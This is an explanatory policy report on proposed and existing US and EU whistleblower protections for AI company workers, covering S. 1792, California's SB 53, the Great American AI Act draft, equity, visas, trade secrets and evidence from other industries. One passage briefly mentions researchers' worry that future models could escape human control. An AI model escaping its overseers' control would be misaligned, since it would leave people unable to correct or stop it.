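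The point about a double burden seems somewhat overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both matters. The requirement may cause more trouble when a worker is the first to notice a danger. A researcher who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day isn't reporting a failure to respond, because the company has had no chance to respond. On a strict reading, the bill might not protect that first warning, which could be the most useful one. The sponsors probably intended the requirement, although Gitau and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been a benign drafting choice. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) also describes the bill as protecting disclosures of "failures to respond to substantial dangers".

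Luskin proposes adding another kind of violation, a company's failure to follow its own safety and security protocols. She says this would have covered many concerns employees have taken to the press, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Workers could identify such a breach more easily than a "substantial and specific danger", though a company could reduce its exposure by making fewer commitments in those protocols.

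The bill's definition of a violation covers only federal law, and Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI. Section 1102.5 already protects California employees who report a breach of SB 53, so the change would matter most to contractors and to workers in states with weaker laws. Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

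S. 1792 would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to defeat a protected report, but not from asking staff to sign one. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues would copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose such an agreement.

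That rule works partly because the SEC can fine companies. Reinstatement and back pay don't help someone who has kept quiet and still has their job, so a similar rule for AI would also need a penalty, which S. 1792 lacks. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to one year in prison for the individuals responsible, or five years in aggravated cases.

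The bill protects paid contractors, but frontier AI companies also rely on outside testers such as unpaid academics and independent evaluation organisations. A researcher at one of these organisations might discover that a company had reported only its favourable test results. The researcher's employer may have a partnership with the company but no paid contract. The company couldn't fire the researcher, but it could cut off access to its models.

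Gitau and colleagues would therefore cover anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress has made similar corrections before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. The proposed AI change would still exclude researchers who test models without an agreement, and Sayidali and colleagues note that these researchers risk lawsuits as well as losing their accounts.

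Many frontier AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so if they lose their jobs, they can also lose the right to stay in the United States. S. 1792 doesn't mention immigration status. A court might treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, but a reinstatement order may come too late for someone who has already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The worker would have to make a credible showing of retaliation but wouldn't have to win the case first.

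**Equity.** The bill doesn't say whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose that exactly half is equity, and that an engineer wins after a year out of work:

| | Pay that counts | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash only** | $278,500 | $557,000 |
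| **Cash and equity** | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |

If back pay covers only cash, doubling it gives the engineer no more than they would have earned by staying, before interest and other damages, because the doubling just replaces the missing equity. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay. They think the bill probably already allows recovery of equity, but courts have often treated its value as speculative, and a California court recently held that stock options are not wages.

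Vested equity raises a separate problem because the worker has already earned it. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which might stop a company from excluding a former employee from a tender offer in retaliation for a report. But the ban applies only if the company acted because of a report or another protected act. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement, which the bill doesn't list as a protected act. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that makes equity clawbacks an express form of retaliation. To help someone in Kokotajlo's position, the sentence would also have to cover a refusal to sign.

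### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill, according to Grassley's office. Bullock and Arnold thought at the time that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and no substantial opposition from industry.

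The bill has made little progress since. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed six cosponsors in June 2026, only one of whom sat on the 23-member committee. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, another tracker, still listed the bill in committee in July, with no hearings or other activity. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

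In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also tried a faster route, filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. The original bill, S. 1792, already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment improves on it by adding them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as SA 6115, one of more than 230 filed on 24 June. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could call it up later. There is no public sign that the Senate has voted on it.

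*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The third federal proposal is part of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, who also sponsors the House companion to S. 1792, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft to invite comments before introducing the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

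The whistleblower section in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, opens in almost the same words as S. 1792. It also offers reinstatement, double back pay and damages to employees and contractors. However, the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection only for people who report a violation of federal AI law, which would not cover an employee who reported a lawful danger.

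Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect and S. 1792 the "gold standard". He argues that the draft's section adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of lawbreaking. It would still help contractors in California, whom section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code leaves out, and its remedies are more explicit than SB 53's. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, doesn't require companies to give staff an anonymous internal reporting process or clear notice of their rights.

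The draft could also remove existing protections. It would preempt (override) state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect frontier safety laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The draft exempts generally applicable laws, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain in force.

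The draft's effect on SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less clear. The chapter applies only to frontier developers, but it governs how they treat their staff rather than how they build models. Bullock says no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent. He expects them to ask whether a law mainly regulates development, or whether companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. The whistleblower chapter might survive that test, because a company can comply without changing its models. If the chapter were preempted, safety staff in California would lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and the draft would give them no federal right to replace it.

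Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger state laws in future. Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix the whistleblower section in a later version.

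## Arguments for and against protecting AI warnings

The federal proposals differ most over whether to protect warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Supporters of protection point out that the people who build and test a model usually learn what it can do before anyone else. The 22 groups that backed S. 1792, quoted by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argued that insiders, not regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies. These insiders often warned about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

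Governments also have few other sources of information. Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that the United States mostly did not require safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration or incident reports. Some states now require incident reports, but companies mostly file them after something has gone wrong.

Protection also places little burden on companies. S. 1792 would only require a company to refrain from retaliating, though in practice the company would also need good records of why it dismissed people. It wouldn't have to delay a release or adopt any safety practice.

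This helps explain why some opponents of AI regulation like the idea. They can want regulators to leave AI development alone and still want officials to hear about serious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53. Bullock and Arnold name Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball as innovation-minded commentators who reacted favourably. Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of S. 1792, also led the push for a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws.

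### Trade secrets and rival states

A frontier company's most valuable knowledge, such as a training method, can fit in one email. An employee who reports a danger may have to explain how a model works or how to make it misbehave, and no court can make that information secret again. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. A foreign government trying to catch up would also want those secrets.

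SB 53 and S. 1792 address this by limiting who can receive a protected report. Congress took a similar approach in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. The act gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that fails to do so can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from them under the act.

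The trade secret immunity covers only reports about a "violation of law," so it has the same gap as most whistleblower statutes. An engineer who sent the Attorney General details of a dangerous but lawful model couldn't rely on it, even if SB 53 protected the report. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 expressly closes the gap, although a court might treat a trade secret lawsuit over a protected report as retaliation.

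The worry about rival states applies more strongly to S. 1792, because the bill protects reports to any member of Congress, and 535 offices won't all guard technical secrets equally well. But the bill also protects employees who report that a company's security is too weak to stop theft, and a rival state would gain more from stealing a model than from reading most whistleblower reports.

Companies might also respond by telling the government less. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley suggests that a proposed Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents might make contractors hesitate to share unfinished models. That is plausible when sharing a model brings it under new reporting rules. A ban on retaliation gives a company no such reason to withhold information, because it applies whether or not the company shares anything.

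### Vague dangers and self-serving claims

Researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, so a company can't always predict which internal disagreements could lead to a legal claim. An employee who expects to lose their job could also present an ordinary dispute as a safety concern. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours the narrower whistleblower section in the Great American AI Act draft partly because disgruntled employees would find it harder to avoid layoffs by making an accusation.

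On vagueness, Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" test for decades. A federal appeals court explained the test in 2010 in the case of Teresa Chambers. She was chief of the US Park Police when she told the Washington Post in 2003 that the force had too few officers to keep people safe, and the government later dismissed her. The court said the test depends on how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" doesn't qualify. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

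Those questions are harder to answer for AI. A test in which a model produced a working cyberattack would probably satisfy the court's criteria, but a researcher's sincere belief that future models will escape human control in ten years probably wouldn't. Some of the most serious worries behind the Right to Warn letter are of that second kind. The standard is therefore less open-ended than its critics fear, but it may protect less than the signatories wanted.

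The draft's narrower scope would do little to prevent the abuse that concerns Cato, since a disgruntled employee can allege a breach of law as well as a danger. The company's right to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway is a better safeguard. A company that chose whom to lay off before it received the report should be able to prove this from its records. A single dismissal soon after a report would be harder to defend, so some underperforming employees will probably keep their jobs for longer.

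Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce on a set of New York City bills in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposed cash rewards for whistleblowers because they could encourage speculative litigation. The SEC's reward programme does attract many low-value tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the about 25,000 tips the agency received in its 2024 fiscal year. But neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers rewards, and the Chamber supports protecting employees and contractors who report legitimate public safety concerns in good faith.

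Business groups have put few other objections on record. The clearest exception is the California Chamber of Commerce's opposition to SB 53. Business groups' silence on S. 1792 doesn't necessarily mean they support it, since the bill has had no hearing and they have had little reason to fight it.

### Candour inside the labs

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2024 that the Right to Warn letter would damage trust inside AI companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his argument at length in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam agreed that some whistleblower protection is necessary, but he thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous.

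Achiam said that AI companies had long let employees warn publicly about catastrophic risk, and that leaders had even supported this, as long as nobody shared confidential information. He argued that if product teams thought a safety researcher might wreck a launch or attack it afterwards, they would stop inviting that researcher to meetings. The company would then make its most sensitive decisions with less safety advice.

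Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people can object internally without losing trust, but Achiam was mainly worried about colleagues who take confidential material outside the company.

Jacob Hilton, a signatory, answered that point more directly. He argued that the public can't easily check whether a company keeps its voluntary safety commitments, and that an employee who sees it break one can report it only to the company. Hilton added that under OpenAI's joining agreements, staff had once risked losing vested equity if the company dismissed them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Employees who misjudged Achiam's one condition could therefore have lost their equity as well as their colleagues' trust.

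Achiam's objection applies less to the laws than to the letter. SB 53 and S. 1792 protect employees who go to the Attorney General but not to a newspaper, and Californian employees have been able to report lawbreaking to the government for decades. Still, a product manager might find a government investigation almost as unwelcome as a news story. How much these laws affect candour in AI labs is unknown.

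### Reports that no agency can act on

If a danger breaks no law, an official who believes the report may have no power to act on it, and the employee may have risked a career for nothing. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented Frances Haugen, supports whistleblower protection but raises a broader concern, fearing that legislators will use it as a substitute for regulating AI. Individual employees would then have to restrain an industry that has invested more than $100 billion, and Congress might feel less pressure to act.

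This is a good argument for passing other laws, but an employee's warning can still be useful without them. It can show legislators what rules they need, and officials sometimes have more power to act on it than they appear to. According to the Cato Institute, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models over an alleged safety vulnerability, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Cato criticises the decision as obscure and improvised. Better information from insiders might have made the decision easier to justify, or shown that it was unnecessary. Such information could also encourage officials to intervene more often, which would worry Cato.

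### Going public

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects warnings to the press or the public. Other proposals and laws do, under certain conditions:

| | When a worker could go public | Subject of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to Warn letter** | After other processes have failed, or at any time until an adequate anonymous process exists | Any risk-related concern |
| **Gitau and colleagues** | After a report brings no adequate action within a reasonable time; if the danger is imminent and serious; or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or hidden evidence | Matters covered by S. 1792, except classified information |
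| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | After a report to the authorities brings no appropriate action, usually within three months; if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public; or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve little | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |

Mowshowitz supports the first three principles of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* but thinks the fourth, on going public, would do more harm than good. In his view, someone who believes the danger is grave enough should break confidentiality and accept the consequences, though he thinks it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm. A law could follow this approach by letting a company fire an employee who went public but forbidding it to sue them or take their vested equity.

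Gitau and colleagues describe protection for going directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, which is broadly true of private companies but not of the federal government. Chambers spoke to a newspaper, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. The law for federal employees generally protects such disclosures unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. S. 1792 uses that law's test for danger but protects reports to far fewer recipients.

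Publicity can also work faster than official channels. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator would produce violent and sexual pictures, and reported this internally. CNBC reported that in March 2024 he published letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and that the company blocked some of the prompts within days. But anyone could test that product, so Jones didn't need to reveal many secrets. Warning the public about an unreleased model would usually require revealing more of them.

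From 2 August 2026, the EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It does not protect reports of lawful dangers, so it sounds narrower than S. 1792. However, the AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. The engineer in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example would have a good case if the model was on sale in the EU. The directive also covers contractors and volunteers. Once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered a penalty, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for the penalty.

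The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Koch and Ganz, two of the people behind the proposed amendments to S. 1792, advised on the channel. The channel offered its users confidentiality, but until August 2026 the directive didn't generally protect them from retaliation.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but might struggle to enforce the directive against an American employer. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act wouldn't help either, because it covers reports to federal, state and local officials, not foreign ones.

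### Company policies and the 2026 letter

New laws would matter less if companies protected whistleblowers well enough themselves. OpenAI has published a policy that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's company-wide code of conduct prohibits retaliation against people who report possible violations of it.

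The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether a policy covers former employees or warnings about dangers that break no law.

Even a good internal policy may not be enough to protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned, while its exit paperwork still put departing employees' equity at risk. The company also writes and interprets its own policy and can change it, whereas an employee with a legal right can at least ask a court to decide a dispute.

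Employees seem freer to give their opinions than they were in 2024. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Only five current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, four of them anonymously. This gives some support to Achiam's view that companies tolerate public concern about AI.

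But people can state a view on policy without revealing anything confidential. A whistleblower may need to reveal an unpublished test result that the company wants to keep secret, which is still risky. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers that autumn over alleged leaks shows that companies still punish employees for suspected leaks.

### Evidence from other industries

Finance provides the best evidence that insiders find wrongdoing others miss. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where a federal law pays insiders who expose fraud against the government, the employees' share was 41%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure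 or had their duties significantly changed.

By mid-2025, the SEC had awarded $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold, or an average of roughly $5 million each.

Whistleblowing also seems to deter fraud. Jaron Wilde compared companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with similar companies. The companies with complaints became less likely to misreport their finances, and the effect lasted at least two years. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the SEC's reward programme by comparing companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies already exposed to it under state laws. Accounting fraud fell by about 12% to 22% more in the newly exposed group.

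These findings apply only partly to AI. Accounting fraud is already illegal, investigators can check a company's books, and the penalties can pay for the rewards. If an AI model is dangerous but legal, there may be no clear rule to enforce and no penalty to collect. The comparison is closer for reports that a company has broken SB 53 or misled its investors. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may already protect employees of publicly traded companies when their reports about AI involve securities fraud.

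Sarbanes-Oxley also shows that a whistleblower law can fail to protect employees. In the law's early years, the Labor Department dismissed complaints from employees of subsidiaries, and employees in general rarely won. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% on appeal to a hearing. He partly blamed officials for reading the law too strictly. Employees also had only 90 days to complain, until Congress doubled the limit in 2010. Under S. 1792, AI workers would have to complain to the same department before they could sue.
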